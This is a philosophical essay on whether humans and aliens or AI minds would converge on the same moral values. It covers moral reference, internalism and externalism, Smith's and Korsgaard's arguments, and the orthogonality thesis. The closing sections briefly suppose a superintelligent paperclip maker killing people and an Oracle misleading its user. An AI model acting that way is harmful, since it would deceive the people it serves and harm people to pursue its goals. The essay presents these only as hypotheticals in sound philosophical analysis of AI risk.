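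By the same reasoning, the visitor and the household do disagree about the medicine. The argument does not show which of them is right, or that either is. Expressivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval instead of representing facts, can explain the disagreement without assuming that both sides' moral terms refer to the same property. The visitor approves of saving the forty, and the household does not. She can still say that the household erred, but she would be expressing her own attitude. Reflection would change what the household does only if it changed the household's attitudes.

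### Replies on behalf of the causal theory

Boyd had already considered communities whose moral words refer to different properties. According to Clarke-Doane, Boyd observed that what each community was investigating would still be independent of its theories and beliefs. Williamson (2025) makes a similar point in reply to Street, who had used such communities to argue against realists like Boyd. Williamson's point is that if two groups do not disagree, that is no evidence that either fails to state mind-independent truths.

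This is a good defence of realism, but it implies that the two species' values need not converge. There would be one set of facts about how individuals flourish and another about how lineages flourish. Both species could learn all of these facts and still live by their own set, so the household would let the forty die again next winter.

A second reply is that people can disagree without referring to the same property. Väyrynen notes that philosophers dispute whether genuine disagreement requires shared reference. The visitor and the household favour different uses of the medicine, and we might be noticing only this conflict when we judge that they disagree. If so, Moral Twin Earth is weaker evidence against the causal theory, although the two sides still conflict over the medicine.

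Väyrynen himself replies that critics have overlooked part of Boyd's theory. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if the causal link between them gives speakers enough access to the property for further inquiry to bring their beliefs about it closer to the truth. Suppose that humans and the lineage species both go on reasoning about ethics, without bias or bad luck. The aliens might come to care about what happens to individuals, humans might come to care about lineages, or both might arrive at some third view. In any of these cases, Väyrynen would say that the two species were probably talking about the same property all along and had competing theories of it. Boyd interprets past disputes about slavery and the divine right of kings in the same way.

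Väyrynen thinks that if the two species' moral views never converged, at most one species would be on the right track about moral goodness. It would then be unclear whether the other was referring to moral goodness at all, and we should not trust our intuition that it was. He also points out that, while Earth has no XYZ, both moral communities encounter both moral properties, since many acts have both. Lineages usually do well when their members are healthy, so the household and the visitor would agree about most ordinary medicine.

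Väyrynen's reply may well save Boyd's theory of reference, but it cannot support a prediction that species will converge. On his account, we would need to know whether careful reflection would lead the two species to agree before we could say whether their moral terms referred to the same thing, so we can't infer future agreement from shared reference.

Reflection may not lead humans and aliens to agree, however. On Street's view, agents who start from different values can reflect well and still disagree. *moral twin earth* (2011), a philosopher's blog post, makes the same point against naturalists who rely on purely procedural reflection, such as making one's beliefs cohere. A naturalist could also require agents to reason in the substantively correct way, but would then have to say which coherent view is correct. The natural facts about the two planets do not seem to favour either view.

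A similar problem arises for individuals. Suppose one member of the household reflects for years and comes to believe that saving the forty would have been dral. On a causal theory, it may be hard to tell whether she has corrected an error or started using the word for something else. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* develops an objection to causal theories based on a single thinker's concepts, so it does not depend on disagreement between communities.

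### Eklund's alternative concepts

Matti Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a problem that also applies to non-naturalists, even though they do not have to explain moral reference by causal regulation. Eklund restates the problem in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026).

Eklund uses "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from that of ordinary descriptive words. For instance, someone who concludes that they ought to leave usually stops deliberating about whether to leave. He imagines a concept, *ought\**, with the same role as *ought* but a different reference. A community might live by what it ought\* to do, and know as much about that as we know about what we ought to do.

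Suppose "dral" expresses such a concept. Then the household ought to have saved the forty, but it ought\* to have saved the one. We can add that people ought to do what they ought to do, and the household can reply that people ought\* to do what they ought\* to do. If we say that there are strong reasons to save the forty, the household can say that there are strong reasons\* to save the one. McPherson's review of the book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, illustrates this with a villain whose motives and actions fit his own community's concepts perfectly. He can answer every criticism we make of him with an equally accurate criticism of us. McPherson calls this the "alarming symmetry".

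The symmetry remains under non-naturalism. If wrongness is a property that no science could discover, there might also be a second, wrongness\*, that the aliens' word refers to. A non-naturalist could insist that only the first is normative, but the aliens could insist just as accurately that only the second is normative\*.

Eklund distinguishes mere realism, which holds that some normative claims are objectively true, from ardent realism, which also holds that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Mere realism is compatible with objective facts about both what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do. Eklund suspects that many realists are ardent realists, but he is not sure that their further claim makes sense. He is inclined to think that once we know what we ought to do and what we ought\* to do, there may be no further fact about which concept to follow.

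If alternative concepts are possible, the household answered its own question correctly, and reflection would only make it more reliable about what it ought\* to do. It could also learn our concept and predict what we would call wrong, much as an anthropologist learns a foreign code of etiquette. Even if internalism is true, that would not bring the species' conduct closer to ours, because its members could be strongly motivated by their judgements about what they ought\* to do.

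### Privileged properties

Realists can resist Eklund by denying that concepts with the same role could refer to different properties. One way is to appeal to reference magnetism, the idea that words refer to some properties more easily than to others. People sometimes call fool's gold "gold", but "gold" refers to the element, partly because the element is a more natural category than a mixture of yellow metals and minerals. Clarke-Doane cites Mark van Roojen as defending the view that normative properties are the most natural candidates for our normative words. If so, "ought" and "dral" could refer to the same property even though the two species apply them to different acts.

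At least one species would then be mistaken about the medicine. If the privileged property concerns individuals, the household was wrong to let the forty die, and it might realize this on further reflection. But privilege determines only what a word refers to, and does not guarantee that anyone can find out about the property. If the word refers to the property despite what speakers say, they could be widely mistaken about it, and debunking arguments give them reason to worry that they are.

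Eklund mainly objects that naturalness seems irrelevant to what anyone should do. He imagines two communities whose words for "tasty" apply to different foods. One community likes foods that contain a particular chemical element, so its word refers to the more natural property, but this would not show that it has better taste. In the case of the household, naturalness might even favour the aliens. Lines of descent are a fairly precise biological category, whereas philosophers still argue about what it is for an individual to flourish. Few people would conclude from this that the household was right to let the forty die.

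Eklund generalises the objection into a dilemma. If "privileged" is a descriptive term, we can learn that a property is privileged without learning whether to follow it. If it means something like "the one we ought to follow", the aliens can say that their property is privileged\*.

Others derive the privilege from ethics. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) appeals to radical interpretation, which means working out from scratch what a creature thinks and means. Roughly, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the creature most reasonable, given true assumptions about what is reasonable. Suppose it is reasonable to feel guilty only about what is wrong. If a species feels guilty about acts it judges to be not dral, we should interpret "not dral" as "wrong" and conclude that the household has false beliefs about wrongness. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord similarly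 proposes that moral terms refer to kinds that matter normatively, whereas "water" refers to a kind that matters in causal explanations. Critics who share Eklund's worry could answer that an alien interpreter would start from assumptions about what is reasonable\* and conclude that we have false beliefs about what is dral.

Eklund is more sympathetic to the idea that normative role alone determines reference, though he is sceptical of this too. R. M. Hare's work illustrates how it could do so. Hare held that moral judgements prescribe actions, apply equally to all similar cases, and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features. If "dral" has the same features and Hare's derivation succeeds, the household misjudged the case by the standards its own word implies. Reflection could then lead it to save the forty without changing its concepts.

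Both conditions are doubtful. Philosophers have challenged Hare's derivation, and the aliens' word may lack one of the features. Perhaps each household thinks only its own lineage matters, and what is dral for one household is not dral for another in the same position. Their word would then have a different role from ours, so a theory on which words with the same role must have the same reference would not apply. But the word would still guide their lives, and they would still let the forty die. Eklund calls this general difficulty the embarrassment of riches. There may be many systems of action-guiding concepts that contain no exact counterparts of ours.

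McPherson thinks Eklund dismisses some realist replies too quickly. He points out that Eklund rejects the appeal to genuinely normative properties in a single paragraph and never gives a detailed account of normative role. Another review, *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), suggests that ardent realists should focus on how normativity appears to us, as something with inherent authority to guide action, and ask whether this could fix reference. Much would then depend on whether "dral" appears to the household in the same way.

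Clarke-Doane doubts that any theory of reference could settle the matter. Suppose an all-knowing linguist proved to the household that "dral" had always referred to the flourishing of individuals. Its members would have to admit they had been misusing the word. But they could introduce a new word for what helps lineages, and they would still have to decide which word should guide them the next time medicine was short.

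## Whether knowing what is right moves an agent to do it

Suppose that "dral" and "ought" do refer to the same thing, and that the household has worked out that it ought to have saved the forty. The next winter brings another illness. Medicine is short, and the household must again choose between one fertile member and forty others. It has put its line of descent first for centuries, and its members still love that line. Will they act differently this time?

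Whether knowing what is right moves an agent to do it depends on how moral judgement relates to motivation, and metaethicists are almost evenly split on that relation. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 41 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45 per cent towards externalism.

### Smith's argument from changes of mind

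In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that motivation reliably follows moral judgement in good and strong-willed people, and that a theory of moral judgement has to explain why. In his example, a woman intends to vote for a libertarian party because she thinks it right, but a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for the social democrats and no longer want to vote for the libertarians.

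Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, sets out the rest of the argument. Internalists can explain the pattern easily. If judging an act right is enough to give someone a motive to do it, a new judgement will bring a new motive. Externalists have to add a desire that exists separately from the judgement. Smith thinks the only desire that could fill this role is a desire to do what is right *de dicto*, meaning a desire to do whatever turns out to be right.

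Smith finds this implausible as an account of good people. They care for their own sake about honesty, their children and friends, and people getting what they deserve. He calls caring only about doing what one believes to be right "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue". A father who comforts his crying son solely because it is right does seem to lack direct concern for him.

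Strandberg replies that externalists rarely need to appeal to a desire to do what is right. A man refuses to give money to beggars because he thinks they will spend it on drugs. He learns that they won't, judges that he ought to give, and starts giving. He wanted to help people in need all along, and that desire explains the change without mentioning rightness. The change is harder to explain if he has revised his view of what makes acts right. Perhaps he used to think that right acts make people better able to look after themselves, and now thinks that they help people in need. Strandberg answers that he probably already wanted to do both, just as an egoist who comes to accept altruism usually had some unselfish impulses before. But Strandberg concedes that we cannot assume this in every case.

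The exceptions matter a great deal for convergence, because two species with very different desires can converge only if at least one of them accepts moral truths that have little or no connection to what it already wants. The household's members love their lineage, but nothing in their history may have led them to care much about relatives who can no longer breed. If externalism is true, their new belief will change what they do only if they want to do what is right, whatever that is. So an externalist who expects very different species to converge has to rely on the motive that Smith calls a fetish.

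Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defends the desire to be moral in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999). According to Wallace's commentary (2001), she accepts that people comply with their moral judgements because of this desire, but denies that it must be their only moral desire or the source of all the others. A father can love his son and also want to do right, and the wish to do right may get him out of bed at night when he is too tired to feel much love. She adds that people who start helping others out of a desire to be moral may come to care about them for their own sake. The household might likewise save the forty out of duty this winter and have grandchildren who save the sick because they care about them.

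This is a good answer to Smith. It would be odd for someone to have a desire to do right and no other moral concern, but externalists don't have to say that anyone is like this. Their explanation therefore works for the good and strong-willed people that Smith started with. But neither side's explanation shows whether an alien species would contain many people of that kind.

### People who are not moved

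Externalists also argue directly against internalism. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink appeals to the amoralist, who accepts that morality requires something of him and asks why he should care. We seem able to imagine such a person, and philosophers since Plato have tried to answer him. But if internalism is true, nobody could sincerely be in his position.

Internalists usually reply that the amoralist uses moral words in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense. When he says that stealing is wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong. Brink accepts that some amoralists are like this, but thinks we can also imagine one who regards moral demands as genuine and is still unmoved. Such a man might even believe that everyone around him is mistaken about which acts are wrong, in which case he could hardly be reporting their opinions.

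Smith compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words reliably with the help of a machine. Many people would deny that she fully grasps what "red" means, because she cannot see red. Smith thinks that the amoralist likewise fails to grasp what "right" means, because he is not motivated to do what he calls right. But externalists deny that motivation plays the same role in grasping moral concepts as visual experience plays in grasping colour concepts, so the comparison will persuade only those who already accept internalism.

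Svavarsdóttir's example is Patrick, who reasons well about moral questions but shows no sign of caring whether he follows his own conclusions. He might agree that people ought to help strangers fleeing political persecution, yet do nothing when one asks him for help. Internalists could say that he has a motive to help, but one so weak that he never acts on it. Svavarsdóttir finds it more plausible that he has no motive at all. Her main argument, though, is that the burden of proof falls on anyone who rules out a possible explanation of Patrick's behaviour before investigating it. She thinks internalists can meet that burden only by assuming that internalism is true. Wallace agrees with her about this form of internalism.

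The internalists' account of Patrick also limits what we could infer about aliens from their view. Internalism, as Strandberg defines it, guarantees only that people who judge an act right are motivated to do it "at least to some extent". If Patrick's motive can be too weak ever to affect what he does, so can everyone else's. A whole species could learn the moral truth, feel a reluctance too faint for any observer to detect, and still let the forty die every winter.

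*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* argues that the dispute rests on an ambiguity in the word "belief". Ordinary speakers distinguish thin belief, which is roughly accepting something as true, from thick belief, which also involves caring about it. On this account, Patrick believes only in the thin sense that he ought to help. The distinction may well explain why each side finds its own position obvious. But it doesn't make the household's conduct easier to predict, because we would still need to know which kind of belief its inquiries produce. Evidence and argument can lead someone to accept that a claim is true, but they are less reliable at making that person care about it.

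### Hume's theory of motivation

The Humean theory of motivation is a modern version of Hume's view that reason cannot move us by itself. It holds that every action requires both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that no belief guarantees a desire. If Maya believes that there is a bakery round the corner, she will go there only if she wants bread, or something else she would get by going, and she could lose that desire while still believing the bakery is there.

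Smith supports the theory by comparing what we do when beliefs and desires fail to match the world. If Maya finds that the bakery has closed, she should give up her belief that it is open. But if she wants it to be open, its closing is no reason to stop wanting that, and she might try to reopen it. A single mental state that was both a belief and a desire would have to end and also persist when it failed to match the world.

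This theory creates the conflict that Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still regards as the central problem of metaethics. Many people find three claims attractive: moral judgements are about an objective matter, they are in some way necessarily connected to motivation, and Hume was right about motivation. But if moral judgements are beliefs about objective facts, and beliefs never guarantee desires, it is hard to see how that necessary connection could exist.

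Expressivists can avoid the conflict by denying that moral judgements are beliefs of this kind. On their view, an alien who sincerely judged cruelty wrong would be motivated to avoid it, but there would be no independent truth for it to discover. Externalists avoid the conflict by denying that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Others reject the Humean theory. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, mentions the view that beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves, and the view that moral judgements are a third kind of attitude with features of both beliefs and desires.

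Rejecting Hume's theory would help the convergence claim most. If some beliefs can motivate by themselves, the household could discover that it ought to save the forty and so come to want to, even if it had never wanted anything similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes one version of this idea, in which rightness and goodness themselves motivate us when we recognize them. J. L. Mackie thought Kant and Sidgwick held something like it, and attacked it in 1977 as part of his argument that there are no objective values. A property that attracted every mind that noticed it, however that mind had evolved, would be unlike anything else we know of. Realists who reject this picture avoid Mackie's objection, but they need another reason to think very different minds would respond to the truth in the same way.

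### Conditional internalism

Smith's solution is to keep all three claims but weaken the one about motivation. He thinks judging an act right is roughly believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this but has no desire to do the act is incoherent, much like someone who thinks all the evidence points to rain but doesn't expect it. Smith concludes that a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

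This is a form of conditional internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily motivates any agent who meets a certain condition. Smith's condition is practical rationality, and other versions require the agent to be psychologically normal. Patrick is then no longer a counterexample, because he may be depressed or irrational in some other way. In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) argues that Smith's defence of the view fails. He also rejects its underlying assumption that our reasons for action depend on what we would want if we were fully rational.

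An alien might not meet either condition. If "psychologically normal" means normal for a human, we have no reason to expect the household's members to qualify. If it means normal for their own species, most of them will qualify, but it may be normal in their species to make moral judgements without being moved by them. A conditional internalist could reply that they aren't really making moral judgements, but this would not change what they do with the medicine.

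Rationality looks more promising, because a species that builds starships must be good at reasoning. But such a species could reason very well about how to achieve its goals and still lack desires that match its moral judgements. Dung makes the same point about superintelligent AI.

Wallace raises a further problem for the rationality condition. He thinks people are irrational when they fail to act or think in line with their own judgements about what they have reason to do. Someone in mid-career who doesn't accept that she has reason to save for retirement is probably imprudent, but she isn't irrational in this sense. Patrick might likewise agree that he has a moral obligation to help strangers but deny that moral obligations give him any reason to act. If he then didn't help, he wouldn't be going against his own judgements about what he has reason to do.

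A whole species could be in Patrick's position. Historians can work out exactly when the code of honour required a gentleman to fight a duel, and see no reason to fight one themselves. Alien philosophers might likewise know what morality requires and see no reason to do it. To be moved by this knowledge, they would also have to discover that moral requirements are reasons to act, and then be rational enough to respond to those reasons.

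Wallace believes that moral requirements give everyone reasons. Otherwise, he says, the desire to be moral would be something that some people just happen to have, like a taste for clams. He infers that agents are necessarily motivated to act morally insofar as they deliberate correctly and are otherwise rational. But correct deliberation includes recognising moral reasons, so we can infer little from this about how an actual species would behave unless we already know that it would recognise those reasons.

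### Whether fully rational agents would want the same things

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith also made the much bolder claim that fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He considered an agent fully rational, roughly, if it had no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that formed the most coherent and unified set possible. He thought that without convergence, what people would want if fully rational would depend on what they happened to want beforehand, and that this was too arbitrary a basis for morality.

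In the 2024 paper, Smith says this requirement covers every possible being whose desires survive criticism. Even if every actual person would end up wanting as much pleasure in the world as possible, the requirement would not be met, because other beings could have ended up wanting something else. Smith's theory therefore makes the existence of moral truths depend partly on what aliens would want. If even one possible species could be fully rational and want something different, there would be no moral truths for humans either.

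David Sobel's *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999) argues that Smith had not given adequate grounds for this claim. If Ana likes wine and Ben likes beer, both could keep their preferences however much they learned. Smith can treat such tastes as part of a person's circumstances, and say that all fully rational agents would want wine-lovers to have wine. But the household could then count its love of lineages as part of its circumstances too. All fully rational agents might agree that beings who love lineages should save the fertile member and that beings who love individuals should save the forty, but they would have converged only in the sense that each approved of the others pursuing their own goals.

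Smith now agrees that his original argument fails, though for a different reason. He had expected moral arguments to become more refined as religious thinking declined and people reasoned better, until everyone who reasoned ideally reached the same conclusions. But an argument is only as credible as its premises. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", whose names allude to the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a coherent set of desires that the other does not share. We couldn't say which of them has reasoned badly without already knowing what is worth desiring. Smith had suggested that people fail to converge because of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he couldn't define either fault without presupposing which desires are worth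 having.

### Future-Tuesday Indifference

Reason might still rule out some desires even if it doesn't select a single set of them. Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that he will mind the pain when it comes.

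*Examples of irrational desires (2007)*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that this preference is irrational because it is arbitrary and treats like cases differently. It also discusses another of Parfit's characters, who cares about other people's welfare only if they are within a mile of him. Parfit did not think that reasons depend on what a person wants. Parfit (2001) writes that our reasons depend on the facts, while our rationality depends on our beliefs. For example, a guest who wrongly thinks her hotel is burning may be rational to jump into a canal, although she has no reason to jump. On this view, how agony feels gives everyone a reason to avoid it on any day of the week.

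Street defends the eccentric in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference (2009)* describes her two versions of the case. If the man starts to care at midnight on Monday, he is at war with himself, because his Monday self arranges an agonising operation that his Tuesday self will try to cancel. If he never cares about Tuesday pain, even while feeling it, he is harder to criticise. Street imagines such a creature, called Indy, who is the product of a strange evolutionary history. Every Tuesday Indy becomes detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals, so it seems quite sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

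The blog post objects that Indy does not really have Future-Tuesday Indifference. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain no longer bothered him. He cares about suffering, and he happens not to suffer on Tuesdays. To test this, we can offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with a machine ensuring that the Tuesday pain feels as bad as it would on any other day. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original character.

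The objection works well against Indy, but it doesn't refute Street's more general position. A creature that chose the suffering on Tuesday could have consistent preferences and know all the relevant facts. To call the creature irrational, we have to rely on the intuition that its preference makes no sense, and Street doubts that this intuition reveals a truth about what everyone has reason to want.

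Even if Parfit is right about his example, it also gives little reason to expect convergence. The household can give many reasons why lineages matter, whereas there is no reason to ignore Tuesdays. A rule against arbitrary distinctions could therefore eliminate some very strange desires and still leave most of the disagreement between species in place. A species could also have a preference even though it is irrational. To predict that intelligent aliens would care about what happens to them on Tuesdays, we would need evidence that creatures tend to lose preferences they recognise as arbitrary.

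### Deriving morality from agency

Constitutivists hope to show that anyone who acts at all is already committed to certain norms. Their argument would apply to aliens regardless of how they evolved.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that reflective beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons, and they get these from their conception of who they are. A doctor, for example, has reasons to treat the sick because she values being a doctor. She could give up this identity, but if she gave up every identity, she would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard infers that anyone who acts for reasons must value being the kind of creature that needs them. She calls this valuing one's humanity, though it would apply equally to a reflective being on another planet. She then argues that reasons are essentially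 shareable, much as the meanings of words are, so valuing our own humanity commits us to valuing everyone else's. This last step is the most doubtful, because the household's members might value their own capacity for reflection because it is theirs, or because it serves the lineage, without seeing any reason to value it in strangers.

Smith now defends his own derivation. He points out that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. For example, once we know what a parasite is, we can rank parasites by how successfully they live off their hosts. Agents are beings that form beliefs about how to satisfy their desires and act on those beliefs, so we can rank agents by how well they do this. The best would be ideal agents, who do what they have most reason to do in their actual circumstances and would also do so in a wide range of others.

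An agent might not succeed in this way if its future self has different desires or if other agents interfere. If an ideal agent's desires merely happened to harmonise with everyone else's, its success would depend on luck, so Smith proposes that certain desires are part of what makes an agent ideal. An ideal agent wants all agents to have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and it wants not to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity. Every possible ideal agent would have these two desires, so Smith thinks he has established a limited form of necessary convergence.

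Smith says the content and weight of the two desires are very vague, and that ideal agents could otherwise live however they liked. They might leave one another in peace while one filled its galaxies with music and another with mathematics. The desires also don't clearly settle what the household should do. Saving the forty would preserve more agents now, but saving the fertile member could lead to more agents later.

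Smith's argument also depends on how much an agent needs the cooperation of others. He considers whether an agent could succeed by dominating others, or by having no contact with them, but thinks such success is too fragile, because circumstances could have been different. A civilization thousands of years ahead of its neighbours might reasonably answer that its circumstances are secure enough.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects to the whole strategy. Even if being an agent requires valuing everyone's humanity, Enoch says, we can imagine a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that lacks this commitment and doesn't care whether it counts as an agent. Someone who moves chess pieces without trying to checkmate her opponent may not be playing chess, but that is a criticism of her only if she has some reason to play chess. Similarly, Enoch argues, the standards of agency bind us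 only if we have a reason to be agents, and we cannot derive that reason from agency itself.

Constitutivists reply that, unlike playing chess, being an agent is not optional, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, as agents do. Leffler (*New Shmagency Worries*, 2019) agrees that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but argues that this reply overlooks shmagents who consider whether to become agents. He concludes that the objection is still a significant problem for constitutivism.

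The constitutivist reply is also limited when applied to aliens, because it is aimed at someone who asks why she should be an agent. An alien species might pursue its goals competently without ever asking that question, and the reply would not give it a new desire. Even creatures who are clearly agents can fall short of the standard that constitutivism describes. Humans, for example, often interfere with one another.

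### Truths that people would rather not know

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their Forethought essay that moral knowledge may not lead to good conduct, whether internalism or externalism is true. They expect the moral truth to be far from what most people now want. If internalism is true, people may therefore choose not to learn it, which may be why we dislike being lectured about our duty to give to charity. If externalism is true, people have less reason to avoid the truth because they can learn it and do nothing, as we may be doing when we accept that we ought to give to charity but don't.

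People can also avoid unwelcome conclusions while still thinking about ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether those aims are wrong. Societies could limit their moral reflection in a similar way. In another example, you are buying your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests any special weight, and would want to spend the money differently. Most people would presumably buy the present anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many would see their fully reflective self as an undesirably alien creature.

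Deliberate avoidance is harder than this suggests, because people can't avoid a truth for fear of what it would make them do unless they have some idea of what it is. If nobody in the household has ever wondered whether the forty matter, nobody has a motive to stop its philosophers from thinking about them. By the time the others see what the philosophers are likely to conclude, some members may already believe it and, if internalism is true, have some motive to act on it and perhaps to spread it. Over thousands of years, this could make avoidance hard to sustain without strict control of what people may discuss. The argument is therefore more worrying for a society that makes permanent decisions early than for one that leaves them open.

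The externalist half of the argument does not apply to people who want to do whatever is right. But Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people today seldom act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality or especially interested in finding out what is good. They mostly want particular things and try to get more of them. We don't know whether aliens would be any different.

### How strong the motive has to be

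The household's members will save the forty only if they want to save them more than they want to protect their lineage. On any of these views, then, a moral motive determines what a species does only if it is stronger than the motives opposing it. How strong it must be depends on what else the species wants and how much it would have to give up.

Wealth might let people act on a weaker motive. If the household had enough medicine for everyone, it could save all forty-one. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss the more general idea that as people get richer, further spending on themselves usually matters less to them, so even a weak wish to do good could eventually lead them to devote most of their wealth to it. But some selfish desires may have no natural limit. A person could want ever more copies of himself, or an ever larger collection of galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the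 world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what that wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires are a small and unusual group, but their giving suggests that great wealth alone does not lead people to act mainly on moral motives.

The table applies each view to a species that has found the moral truth.

| View | Who has a motive to act on the truth? | When does that motive determine what they do? |
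|---|---|---|
| Internalism | Everyone who sincerely accepts it | When it is stronger than all opposing motives. Internalism guarantees only some motive, which may be very weak. |
| Conditional internalism | Those who accept it and are practically rational, or psychologically normal | When they meet the condition and the motive is stronger than all opposing motives. |
| Externalism | Those who want to do what is right, or who already want what turns out to be right | When that desire is stronger than all opposing motives. The judgement alone adds no strength. |
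| Smith's 1994 view | All fully rational members, who would want the same things as fully rational members of any other species | Reliably in fully rational agents. In others, only when it is stronger than all opposing motives. |
| Constitutivism | All ideal agents, who on Smith's 2024 version want to help and not to interfere | Reliably in ideal agents. Others can fall short, and the view sets no minimum strength for their motives. |

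## The orthogonality thesis and minds with arbitrary goals

Most people love their children, dislike pain and depend on one another, so a moral argument can appeal to things they already care about. Other minds might care about none of these things. We can imagine a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and that is far better than any human at achieving its goals. If such a machine is possible, intelligence alone does not lead every mind to the same values, even if there are objective moral truths.

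### The thesis and its sense of "intelligence"

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form. It describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so a mind with "more or less any" degree of intelligence might have "more or less any final goal".

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone can be intelligent in this sense whether or not their goals are worth pursuing. Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday Indifference could be a brilliant planner, and Bostrom takes no position on whether he is irrational. Bostrom prefers this narrow sense because he wants to predict what different systems would do, and a machine that plans well could change the world enormously even if philosophers considered its goals absurd.

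The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says that his claim is about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's) whatever goal they chose.

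### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

If Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire, the orthogonality thesis is easy to defend, because a mind could learn every truth without acquiring a new final goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes what it calls the motivating belief objection, which applies if Hume was wrong. Perhaps some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them. If more intelligent minds have more true beliefs, a sufficiently intelligent mind would have to have some goals and could not have others.

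Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even then. An agent might have a desire so strong that it outweighs any motive its beliefs produce. The paperclip maker could feel some reluctance to kill people and kill them anyway. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that a staunch realist would reject this because they think moral beliefs are likely to be the overwhelming motives. But internalism implies only that moral beliefs provide some motivation. The realist would need a further argument that they outweigh every desire a mind could have, including desires that an engineer had made as strong as possible.

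A mind might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring the moral beliefs that would motivate it. Bostrom suggests that an agent could plan flawlessly but lack some faculty it would need to fully comprehend moral facts. Philosophical Disquisitions finds this hard to refute, because Bostrom needs to show only that skill at getting what one wants does not guarantee true beliefs about every subject, not that intelligent machines would be ignorant in general.

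Finally, Bostrom suggests that a powerful system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about motivating beliefs would not apply to it. This is his least convincing suggestion, because a system that predicts and plans must somehow represent how the world is and what it is trying to bring about, and it is unclear what else having beliefs and desires would require.

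### Arguments from possible agents

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong sets aside the debate about moral realism and tries to show directly that minds with arbitrary goals can exist. He defends a slightly narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, so long as the goal does not refer to the agent's own intelligence and is simple enough to use. For example, an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could not function.

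Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward. We can define the reward however we like, so for any measurable goal there is a version of AIXI that pursues it. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a similar agent, with unlimited resources and some goal G, that tries to design a machine of ordinary size with the same goal. If it could succeed, a machine with goal G can exist in our universe, even though its designer can't.

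Someone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that, for some goal G, every attempt to create an intelligence with that goal would fail. This includes attempts by a human society with a million years, vast resources and a powerful incentive to build such a machine, and attempts by any alien society. They also have to say that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an intelligence. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

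He also considers an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If we could build one, we could connect it to a much less intelligent machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. That machine would ask the Oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips, then take that option. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies that such a superintelligence is possible must therefore deny that Oracles are possible.

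A realist who thinks moral truths motivate anyone who understands them could accept this conclusion. If the Oracle understood that killing people is wrong, it might refuse to answer, or mislead the paperclip maker. Armstrong could reply that the Oracle needs to know only what causes what, which it could know without knowing any moral truths. This seems right unless understanding other things requires moral understanding.

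Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could be false, which he calls incompleteness and convergence. Incompleteness means that superintelligences we design could not have certain large categories of goals. Convergence means that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would refute the thesis without making minds agree, since their goals could still differ in countless other ways. Convergence would require every designer to fail to give a machine a goal outside that set, even designers who foresaw the problem and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong adds that engineers' mistakes are not evidence for convergence, because they could just as easily make machines' goals more varied.

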